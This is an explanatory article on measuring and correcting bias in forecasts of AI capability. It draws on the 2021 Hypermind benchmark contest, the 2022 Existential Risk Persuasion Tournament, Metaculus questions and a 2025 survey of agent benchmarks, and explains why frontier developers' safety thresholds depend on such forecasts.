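# Correcting AI capability forecasts for past underestimation of progress

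## Capability forecasts and how their bias is measured

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of how well AI systems will perform a task, or when they will first be able to perform it. Most forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Forecasters usually predict the state of the art, which is the best score that any system has reached on the benchmark by a given date. Between 2021 and 2025, they often predicted too little progress. In a large 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics) gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters could measure their past error and add it to the next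 forecast, but whether that works depends partly on the kind of error.

### Why anyone forecasts dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments care about these forecasts because of capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that a developer or government names in advance as dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds appear throughout the company policies collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a system that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic pairs this threshold with filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and protection for the model's weights, the learned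 numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A higher threshold covers systems that could replace the few specialists able to design novel weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at that threshold to reach about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research institute.

Some of these safeguards take years to build. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to make the fifth level possible for US laboratories within three years. IFP, a Washington think tank, judged that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. RAND argued in its report on model weights that, if AI advances rapidly, adequate security requires investment "starting today". The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum,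 an industry group, gives lead time as a reason to set thresholds early.

Suppose a developer needs three years to build a safeguard and starts work in 2028 because it expects to reach the threshold in 2031. If it reaches the threshold in 2029, its model will need the safeguard when only about a third of the work is done. Anthropic's earlier policy was to pause development and deployment in such cases until the protections were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. This makes it more important to get the date roughly right.

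Dates arguably matter less than this suggests. Under an "if-then commitment", reaching a capability threshold triggers measures that the developer chose beforehand, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that such commitments partly remove the need to predict when the threshold will be reached. This seems right for measures that a company can put in place within a week, but if a data center takes three years to secure, the developer still needs a forecast to know when to start.

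Some safety rules for AI developers already use capability forecasts. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, commit to estimating when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on aggregate forecasts. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for extra safeguards during development on models "forecasted to reach" its Critical level. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology and had already put early versions of the safeguards on models below that level.

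For weapons, the quantity that matters is usually uplift, which is how much better people do with AI help. Measuring it directly requires trials with human participants, which can take months, while new models appear weekly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes using regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, with separate predictors for biology and cyberattacks. If an approach like this works, a forecast of benchmark scores is also an indirect forecast of uplift.

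### What forecasters submit, and who they are

The answer to a forecasting question may be a number, such as the state of the art on a mathematics benchmark next June, or a date, such as the year in which an AI system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible answers. In practice, few people specify the whole distribution. They give a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and perhaps a 10th and a 90th percentile, which bound an 80% range. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) prefer distributions to single numbers in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a guide to software for scoring forecasts, because a distribution also records how unsure the forecaster was. Readers need that record to tell whether the forecaster had allowed for an outcome far from the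 median.

A forecasting question resolves when the observed outcome settles it. One question in a US intelligence tournament, posed in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership within four months. It did not, so the question resolved as "no". Questions about AI often take much longer to resolve, so evidence about bias arrives late and in small batches. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant maker, commissioned 111 AI questions in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and by June 2023 only 69 had resolved unambiguously.

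The word "superforecaster" comes from those intelligence tournaments, whose organizers gave the title each year to the most accurate 2% of participants (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*). The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy ran its questions on Metaculus, an open platform where anyone can submit forecasts. Each question drew between 25 and 100 people, and the site combined their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a standing survey that will question a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years.

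These groups forecast results on two kinds of test. A knowledge benchmark consists of questions with short, checkable answers, such as exam or competition problems. An agentic task requires an AI system to take many steps with tools, for example to fix software or operate a computer. People who underestimate progress on one may not underestimate it on the other by the same amount, or at all.

### Bias, scatter and overconfidence

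A forecast's signed error is the outcome minus the median forecast, so a positive error means the forecaster underestimated progress. For dates, and for tests where a lower score is better, the sign must be flipped to keep that meaning. In a hypothetical example, three people forecast the top score on the same five benchmarks, each giving a median and an 80% range. Their errors are in percentage points.

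| Forecaster | Signed errors | Average | 80% range | Outcomes inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +10, +9, +11, +10, +10 | +10 | ±8 | 0 of 5 |
| Tom | +12, −11, +9, −14, +4 | 0 | ±18 | 5 of 5 |
| Ines | +4, −5, +4, −4, +1 | 0 | ±2 | 1 of 5 |

Ruth and Tom both typically miss by 10 points, but Ruth's forecasts are always too low. Bias is the average signed error over many forecasts, and raising all of Ruth's forecasts by 10 points corrects it, leaving errors of a point or less. Tom's errors are scattered around an average of zero, so shifting the forecasts would not help, but averaging them with other people's could. If four people forecast as Tom does and their errors are independent, the mean of their medians will typically miss by half as much. Averaging the forecasts of four people like Ruth would still give a result 10 points too low.

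Ines's forecasts come closest of the three, but she is very overconfident, meaning that her ranges are too narrow to contain the outcome as often as she claims. Her 80% ranges contained one outcome in five. Widening them to ±4 would capture four in five, as 80% ranges should. Ruth's ranges contained even fewer outcomes, but they would contain all of them after the shift, so widening them would have been the wrong correction. Bias can look like overconfidence if one only counts how often the ranges miss.

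Real forecasters have all three faults at once, and an observer can't tell them apart from a single outcome. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) define bias as predictable error and noise, or scatter, as unpredictable error. Their example is forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads, which has a probability of 0.25. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0.36, which is too high every time. Someone who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two will answer 0 if it was tails and 0.5 if it was heads. Those answers average 0.25, which is correct, but their variation has nothing to do with the outcome. An observer would learn very little from one answer by either person, but could distinguish the two patterns over many rounds.

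Satopää and colleagues add a third component, information, for the relevant facts that a forecaster uses. The components can change separately. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same split to language models trained to forecast, and one training reward gave the largest estimated improvement in bias while another gave the largest in information.

The usual ways of improving forecasts mostly reduce noise, the random scatter among forecasts. Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction played the dominant role in every intervention they studied in the geopolitical tournaments, including training meant to remove bias. In a later paper, they found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that taking the median of many forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard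 deviation over individuals, but if every forecast is too low, the median will be too low as well. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) treats aggregation as two steps, first removing the bias and then combining the forecasts.

### Outcome percentiles

Signed error ignores how unsure the forecaster was. A miss of 10 points is minor if the forecaster's 80% range was 40 points wide, but startling if it was 4 points wide. The outcome percentile accounts for this uncertainty. It is the probability *F*(*x*) that the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or lower, where *x* is the actual result. A value of 0.5 means that the outcome matched the forecaster's median, and a value of 0.97 means that the forecaster gave only a 3% chance to anything higher.

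If a forecaster's distributions are right, these values spread evenly from 0 to 1, because one outcome in ten falls below the stated 10th percentile, another one in ten falls between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. In symbols, the chance that *F*(*x*) is at or below any value *u* between 0 and 1 is *u*. Bosse and colleagues and *Forecasting* (2020), a reference work on the field, both describe the shapes that uneven spreads take. Values that pile up at one end indicate bias. A U shape, with values piled up at both ends, indicates ranges that are too narrow, and a hump in the middle indicates ranges that are too wide.

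All five outcomes lay above the 90th percentile of Ruth's forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see an outcome that high on about one question in ten, and on five out of five only once in 100,000 tries if the questions were independent. But Bosse and colleagues warn that outcome percentiles are often correlated, and they advise against formal tests of whether the percentiles are evenly spread in most applied work. For example, a single new AI model can set the record on five benchmarks in the same week, and those five surprises are closer to one independent surprise than to five.

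Outcomes can be spread evenly across the forecast percentiles even when forecasts are biased, because opposite errors can cancel out. Open Philanthropy pooled the resolved Metaculus questions, reversing those where lower numbers meant faster progress, and found outcome percentiles consistent with no bias. Splitting the questions by category showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Any average error therefore depends on which questions are included.

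### Points, log-odds and hours

The size of a signed error also depends on the unit. A forecast of 50% with an outcome of 60% misses by 10 percentage points, as does a forecast of 89% with an outcome of 99%. In the first case, the AI system fails on 40 questions in a hundred instead of the expected 50. In the second, it fails on one instead of 11, which is a much bigger surprise. Correcting forecasts in percentage points can also produce impossible scores, since adding 10 points to a forecast of 95% gives 105%.

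Measuring misses in log-odds avoids this. The log-odds of a score *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), which is 0 at 50%, rises without limit as *p* approaches 100%, and falls without limit as *p* approaches 0%. A score of 60% converts to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the first miss, from 50% to 60%, measures 0.41. The second, from 89% to 99%, measures 2.50, about six times as much. Adding 0.41 to the log-odds of a 95% forecast gives 96.6%, which is still a possible score. However, scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, and scores below 25% mean little on a test with four-option questions, where guessing alone earns about 25%. Outcome percentiles avoid these problems because changing the scale leaves the order of possible outcomes unchanged.

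A common unit for agentic tasks is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding where the curve crosses a chosen rate, such as 50%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Thresholds can also be defined as time horizons. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), one cyberattack threshold is 50% reliability on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

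### The assumption behind a correction

A bias correction is an easily computed shift applied to a new forecast to cancel the bias measured in old ones. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) describes the simplest version for central bank forecasts, which adjusts a new forecast by the average of the last several errors. It states the method's assumption that "recent forecast errors provide a reliable basis for adjusting future predictions", which means the next error has to resemble the last ones. Only an out-of-sample test, which judges the correction on forecasts not used to estimate it, can show whether this holds. The correction also has to be compared with simpler sources, such as trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change.

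There are two reasons to doubt that new AI forecasts resemble the old ones. First, the old errors come largely from knowledge benchmarks, while many of the thresholds concern agentic tasks or uplift. Second, AI forecasters have now had the chance to read about their past errors and may have already corrected for them. Satopää and colleagues had to assume that forecasters were unaware of their bias in order to estimate it, since forecasters who knew of a bias and wanted a good score would remove it themselves. Adding the old error to new forecasts may therefore correct for it twice.

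## Forecasts of mathematics and knowledge tests, 2021 to 2025

Two studies supply most of the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The first is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened on the forecasting platform Hypermind in August 2021. The second is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Reviewers still rely on the first study. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, cites it as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated progress". Both studies included questions on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The best scores on these benchmarks are now so near the maximum that new forecasts would be of little use, but any measurement of the past bias has to start with them.

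### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the state of the art on four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four dates, with more money on the later ones. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. The participants were professional forecasters on a commercial platform. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, loosely calls them superforecasters, but not all of them had earned that title in the intelligence tournaments.

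MATH consists of about 12,000 school mathematics problems, many of them hard competition problems, and the AI system has to produce the answer itself. One algebra problem asks where the line through (5, 10) parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 crosses the *y*-axis (the answer is −10). The test's creators recruited computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%, while the best AI system scored about 7%. They found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and thought that substantial progress would take better algorithms. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in dozens of subjects, with questions from sources such as practice exams for graduate school. Guessing earns about 25%, experts in each subject would score about 90%, and the best AI system scored 44% when the contest opened.

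The other two benchmarks tested computer vision rather than language. On Something Something v2, a system must name the action in short videos of people handling objects. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness by having a system classify small pictures altered slightly to fool it.

For June 2022 the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The outcomes were 50.3% and about 68%, which exceeded the forecasts by about 38 and 11 percentage points, or 1.9 and 0.5 in log-odds. Both outcomes fell in the far tail of the forecast distributions, and the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had expected the MATH score to rise by about 6 points in the first year, and it rose by 43.

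The forecasters made big errors only on the two tests that language models take. Their predictions for the other two benchmarks, which people quote less often, were closer. They predicted 73.0% on the video benchmark, and the outcome was somewhat higher. They predicted 70.4% on the adversarial images, and the outcome was somewhat lower, so they had expected too much progress there. Both outcomes fell where the forecasters had put a fair amount of probability.

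These may just have been poor forecasts. The prizes were modest, and on some questions Hypermind's form limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which makes a miss look more extreme than it should. One experienced participant later guessed there was a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU outcome fell outside their 90% range, but was 90% sure that the MATH outcome would have landed above the 95th percentile even without the limit.

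Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, who used software without such limits. The MATH score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had expected less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. So neither lazy forecasting nor a clumsy form seems to explain the surprise on MATH, though the form may partly explain why the MMLU miss looked so extreme.

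A jump this large had a precedent. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who knew of such cases could reasonably have assigned more than a very small probability to a MATH score of 50%.

### The day the question resolved

Minerva, a Google language model, produced the result that settled the MATH question. Google made Minerva by further training its existing model PaLM on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that PaLM solved 8.8% of the MATH problems and Minerva 33.6%. Minerva's score rose to 50.3% when they had it write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

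Google released this result on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence. The best published score the day before was 6.9%, the same as when the contest opened ten months earlier. If the question had closed on June 29, the signed error would have been −6 points instead of +38, and the contest's best-known result would have been an example of forecasters expecting too much progress in mathematics.

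A third figure, 19.1%, falls between these. Lewkowycz and colleagues measured it by running the test on davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available model. Others with access to that model could have measured a similar score earlier, which would have made the error about +6 points. The state of the art includes only results that somebody has measured and announced, so forecasting it partly means forecasting when people will publish. A capability can exist for months before it becomes public. One person who took part in both studies stayed out of the tournament's MMLU question after learning the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, long before the public did.

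The coincidence hardly affects the direction of the longer-range errors, because a release on July 1 would have left the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 just as far below the outcome. It greatly affects the size of the first-year error, which many accounts quote alone. When a score stands still for ten months and then jumps by 43 points, the error on any single date depends mostly on whether that date falls before or after the jump. Anyone who used the first-year figure as a bias correction would be adding 38 points because of a one-day difference in the release date.

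### Longer-range forecasts of MATH

The forecasts for later years, which the same people made in the summer of 2021, are less sensitive to the exact date.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +38 | +1.9 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +49 | +2.2 |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least +39 | at least +1.6 |
| June 2025 | 52% | about 97.3% | +45 | +3.5 |

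The 2024 row gives a lower limit because a record score can't go down. The 2025 outcome comes from a widely used subset of 500 MATH problems, which researchers adopted as the full test became too easy.

Measured in points, the error grew between the first and second years but was no larger by the fourth. This is partly because scores can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 52% can't be more than 48 points too low. In log-odds, the error nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, though the 2025 figure is sensitive to small changes in the score. Five more correct answers on the 500-problem subset would raise it from 3.5 to about 4.0. Whether the error grew with how far ahead the forecast was therefore depends largely on the unit, and corrections in points and in log-odds based on this table would give quite different results for a new four-year forecast.

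A forecaster who gets the technology right can still miss by 10 or 15 points because of the contest's rules on which results count. The 69.6% for 2023 came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The same researchers had a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data that the rules disallowed. The rules also excluded calculators and other software. A model with a code interpreter reached 84.3% in the summer of 2023, shortly after the question's date.

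Time is probably the more useful measure for safety planning. The forecasters' median path reached 50% on MATH in about May 2025, almost four years after the forecast, but Google published such a score in June 2022, ten months after it. Steinhardt had been startled by how optimistic the forecast of 52% for 2025 was, and had doubted that his own range would have included 50%.

These four errors are not separate pieces of evidence, because the forecasters chose all four numbers at the same time and from the same view of the field. Once Minerva had scored 50.3%, their forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were certain to be too low, and further progress of more than a couple of points would make the 2025 forecast too low as well.

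### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022, starting just as the first Hypermind results came in. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes four stages in all, in which teams discussed each question and wrote up their reasons.

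The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because accuracy prizes make little sense for questions about 2100, the organizers instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say on those questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views.

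By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI results that beat expectations: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (the leading competition for school students). The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

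| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave more probability than the superforecasters to all four outcomes. On MATH, part of the gap may have arisen because the experts followed the news more closely. The superforecasters' first-round forecast for 2024, which most of them submitted around July 2022, had a 95th percentile of 55%. This was less than five points above Minerva's existing score, which suggests that many of them hadn't heard of Minerva. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, but the outcome still surprised them.

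The expert column may be based on very few people's forecasts. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered the tournament's question on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that artificial general intelligence exists, and nine answered a question on when advanced AI would arrive. Each question was answered by between 27 and 34 superforecasters. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, two or three who expected unusually fast progress could account for much of the difference between the groups.

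### What a low probability shows about bias

The superforecasters' 9.7% is a probability, not a signed error, so it doesn't measure the size of their bias. It is evidence of bias only if it is the probability of a result *at least as high* as the outcome, which is 1 minus the outcome percentile. That is the natural reading here, and under it the 9.3% on MATH means that the outcome fell at about the superforecasters' 91st percentile. If the figure were instead the probability of a band of scores containing the outcome, a low value might show only that the forecaster was unsure. For example, a forecaster who divides the possible scores into ten bands and gives each of them 10% will have given 10% to the outcome whatever happens.

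Correcting the next forecast requires the size of the miss in points, which the 21.4% figure doesn't give. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. If they gave a 21.4% chance to a result at least as high as the outcome, the outcome was between those two scores, so their median was less than 15 points too low. That error is much smaller than the Hypermind forecasters' 38 points, and the outcome was within the experts' range.

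The figures give a rough idea of how unlucky the forecasters would have to be if they had no bias. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, these probabilities would spread evenly from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. The probability that four independent values of this kind add up to *s* or less is *s*⁴/24, for *s* up to 1. The superforecasters' four values add up to 0.389, which gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000. For the experts, the probability is about 1 in 25.

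The Olympiad result should probably not count in this calculation. The question was in which year an AI system would win gold, so if none had done so by 2025, the question would still have been open and would not have been included in the average. Without it, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. The four outcomes were also far from independent. In the extreme case, where all four reflect a single surprise, the chance of an average this low is the average itself.

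| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent outcomes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Three independent outcomes, without the Olympiad | 1 in 120 | 1 in 8 |
| One surprise behind all four | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |

The superforecasters look biased under most of these assumptions. The evidence of bias is much weaker for the experts, whose results in the last two rows are consistent with bad luck.

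The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the same tournament had overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

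So the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and a correction that pushed all their technology forecasts toward faster progress would have made the climate ones worse. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own subject. If so, the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to move fast.

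### How many surprises there were

The first year of the contest and the tournament together give eight AI outcomes, seven of them above the forecast. Much of that count is repetition, because MATH and MMLU appear in both studies and the Olympiad, like much of MATH, is competition mathematics. The same models also raised the best scores on several tests. Minerva set the MATH record and, in the same paper, raised the best score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU from 54.9% to 75.0%. Steinhardt calculated that combining Minerva's answers on that part with the previous best model's answers on the rest would have raised the best score on the whole of MMLU to about 74%. A year later GPT-4 held the MMLU record at 86.4%, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the MATH record.

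Later accounts add citations but no new observations, and they sometimes make the record look more consistent than it was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the contest's second year as another underestimate, citing the MATH outcome, which fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile. That is slightly below his median, so he had predicted a little too much progress on MATH.

A standard formula shows how much such overlap reduces the evidence. If *n* errors have equal variance and each pair has correlation *ρ*, their average is as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent errors. Nobody has measured *ρ* for these forecasts. If it is 0.2, the eight outcomes are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. If it is 0.5, which seems more realistic for tests that the same few models take, they are equivalent to 1.8. At that correlation, no number of similar benchmarks from the same years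 would be equivalent to more than two independent observations, so better evidence about the bias has to come from other kinds of task or from other years.

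## Forecasts of agent tasks and real-world effects

Besides scores on exam-style tests such as MATH and MMLU, forecasters have predicted how AI would do on tasks with many steps, how fast the field would grow, how much people would pay for AI, and how much faster people would work with it. Some of these forecasts were too high and others too low.

### The Metaculus questions, split by kind

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned questions from Metaculus on four topics: the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks, computing power (including the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers), the number of papers researchers would post in a subfield, and economic indicators such as the market value of certain technology companies. Open Philanthropy tested the 69 resolved forecasts for bias, both together and by topic.

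The test uses outcome percentiles, taken from Metaculus's combined forecast at the moment each question closed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for their largest departure from the even spread that well-calibrated forecasts would produce:

*D* = the maximum, over all *u* from 0 to 1, of |(share of values at or below *u*) − *u*|

With 69 values, *D* has to exceed about 0.16 to rule out an even spread at the conventional 5% level. The pooled Metaculus values passed this test, but biased forecasts can pass it too. If no outcome fell below the 15th percentile and the outcomes were spread evenly above it, the forecasters would be underestimating progress, yet *D* would be only about 0.15.

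Pooling the results also hid opposite errors, since forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on computing power and paper counts. Economic outcomes were also slightly below the forecasts, though chance could explain that. The 95% confidence interval for the average percentile on benchmarks did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the interval for economic outcomes by only two percentage points. These intervals treat the questions as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

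The pooled result depends on the mix of questions. If, hypothetically, the average percentile were 0.65 on benchmark questions and 0.35 on all others, a tournament with equal numbers of each would average 0.50 and look unbiased. With twice as many benchmark questions as others, the same forecasters would average 0.55.

Open Philanthropy's analyst considered whether the split means that people generally underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate its effects on the world, but had doubts. Most TOP500 machines run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how well people forecast the effects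 of widely used AI.

The tournament forecasts were also not very good, even with prize money on offer. They averaged 0.70 on Metaculus's scale, where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. About 30% of them scored below 0. The forecasters were overconfident as well as biased. When a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas a calibrated forecaster would have four times as many outcomes in the second range as in the first.

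The first-year MATH result depended on a paper that came out the day before the deadline, but none of the biggest misses seemed to depend on such a late paper. Forecasts on questions of less than a year were about as accurate as those on questions of about two years.

Earlier rounds on the same site showed no underestimation. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts showed no bias on a separate set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, though only 34 of those questions had resolved.

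### Agent benchmarks in 2025

For a better test of agentic tasks, there is a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran on what would happen during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed the results together with the survey's organizers. Four of its five benchmarks consist of agentic tasks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. A score of 0 matches the code that the AI system starts with, and 1 matches human experts.
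- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
- Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has 361 computer-use tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

The fifth, FrontierMath, is a knowledge benchmark of several hundred extremely hard math problems. The survey also asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and for the percentage of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

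| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
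| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Some starting values rose while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced its o3 model.

These forecasts were much more accurate than the 2021 forecasts of MATH. The signed errors on the four benchmarks scored in percent are −7, +20, +13 and +1 points, which average +6.6. The standard error of that average is about 6 points, so the true bias could easily be zero. In log-odds, the four errors are −0.55, +1.03, +0.57 and +0.03, and the largest is about half the size of the first-year error on MATH.

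The survey's forecast for FrontierMath, its only knowledge benchmark, was almost exactly right, while its two large underestimates were on hacking and computer use. These results don't support the idea that people underestimate progress on exam-style tests more than on agentic tasks.

Some of these errors depend heavily on how evaluators measured the outcome. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The benchmark's maintainers keep changing it, and altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from different months are hard to compare. On FrontierMath, respondents saw a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's own testing of o3, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's testing, which often gives lower scores. The RE-Bench outcome came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Newer models from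 Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if tested, in which case the forecast was too low.

The last column of the table is less informative than it looks. About 130 people gave an 80% range for Cybench, but all of those ranges were checked against the same outcome, so the 70% reflects a single event. Across the seven questions, an average of 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents claimed. Only the revenue question had a share far below 80%.

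AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Almost three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People with these views presumably expect faster progress than most superforecasters. Their good forecasts of benchmark results may therefore show that a group of AI enthusiasts was well calibrated about 2025, but not that forecasters in general had stopped underestimating progress.

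### Revenue and public concern

The survey's revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Misreading the question was probably not the main cause. The question asked for annualized revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have forecast the full-year total instead, which would be lower for a growing company. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full-year total.

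An outdated starting value probably mattered more. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4 from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure could account for about half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest is due to revenue growing faster than the forecast implied, by a factor of about 4.8. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had in earlier years.

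A bias correction should exclude error caused by an outdated starting figure, because the next survey may give a current one. Multiplying a new revenue forecast by 1.9, the ratio of the 2025 outcome to the earlier forecast, would correct for the outdated figure even if the new survey gave a current one.

The forecast for public concern was too high, at 3.2 times the outcome, which was a proportionally larger error in the opposite direction. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to attract much more public attention. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents chose a small round number such as 1% or 2%. The average error on such a question is weak evidence of how people reason about AI.

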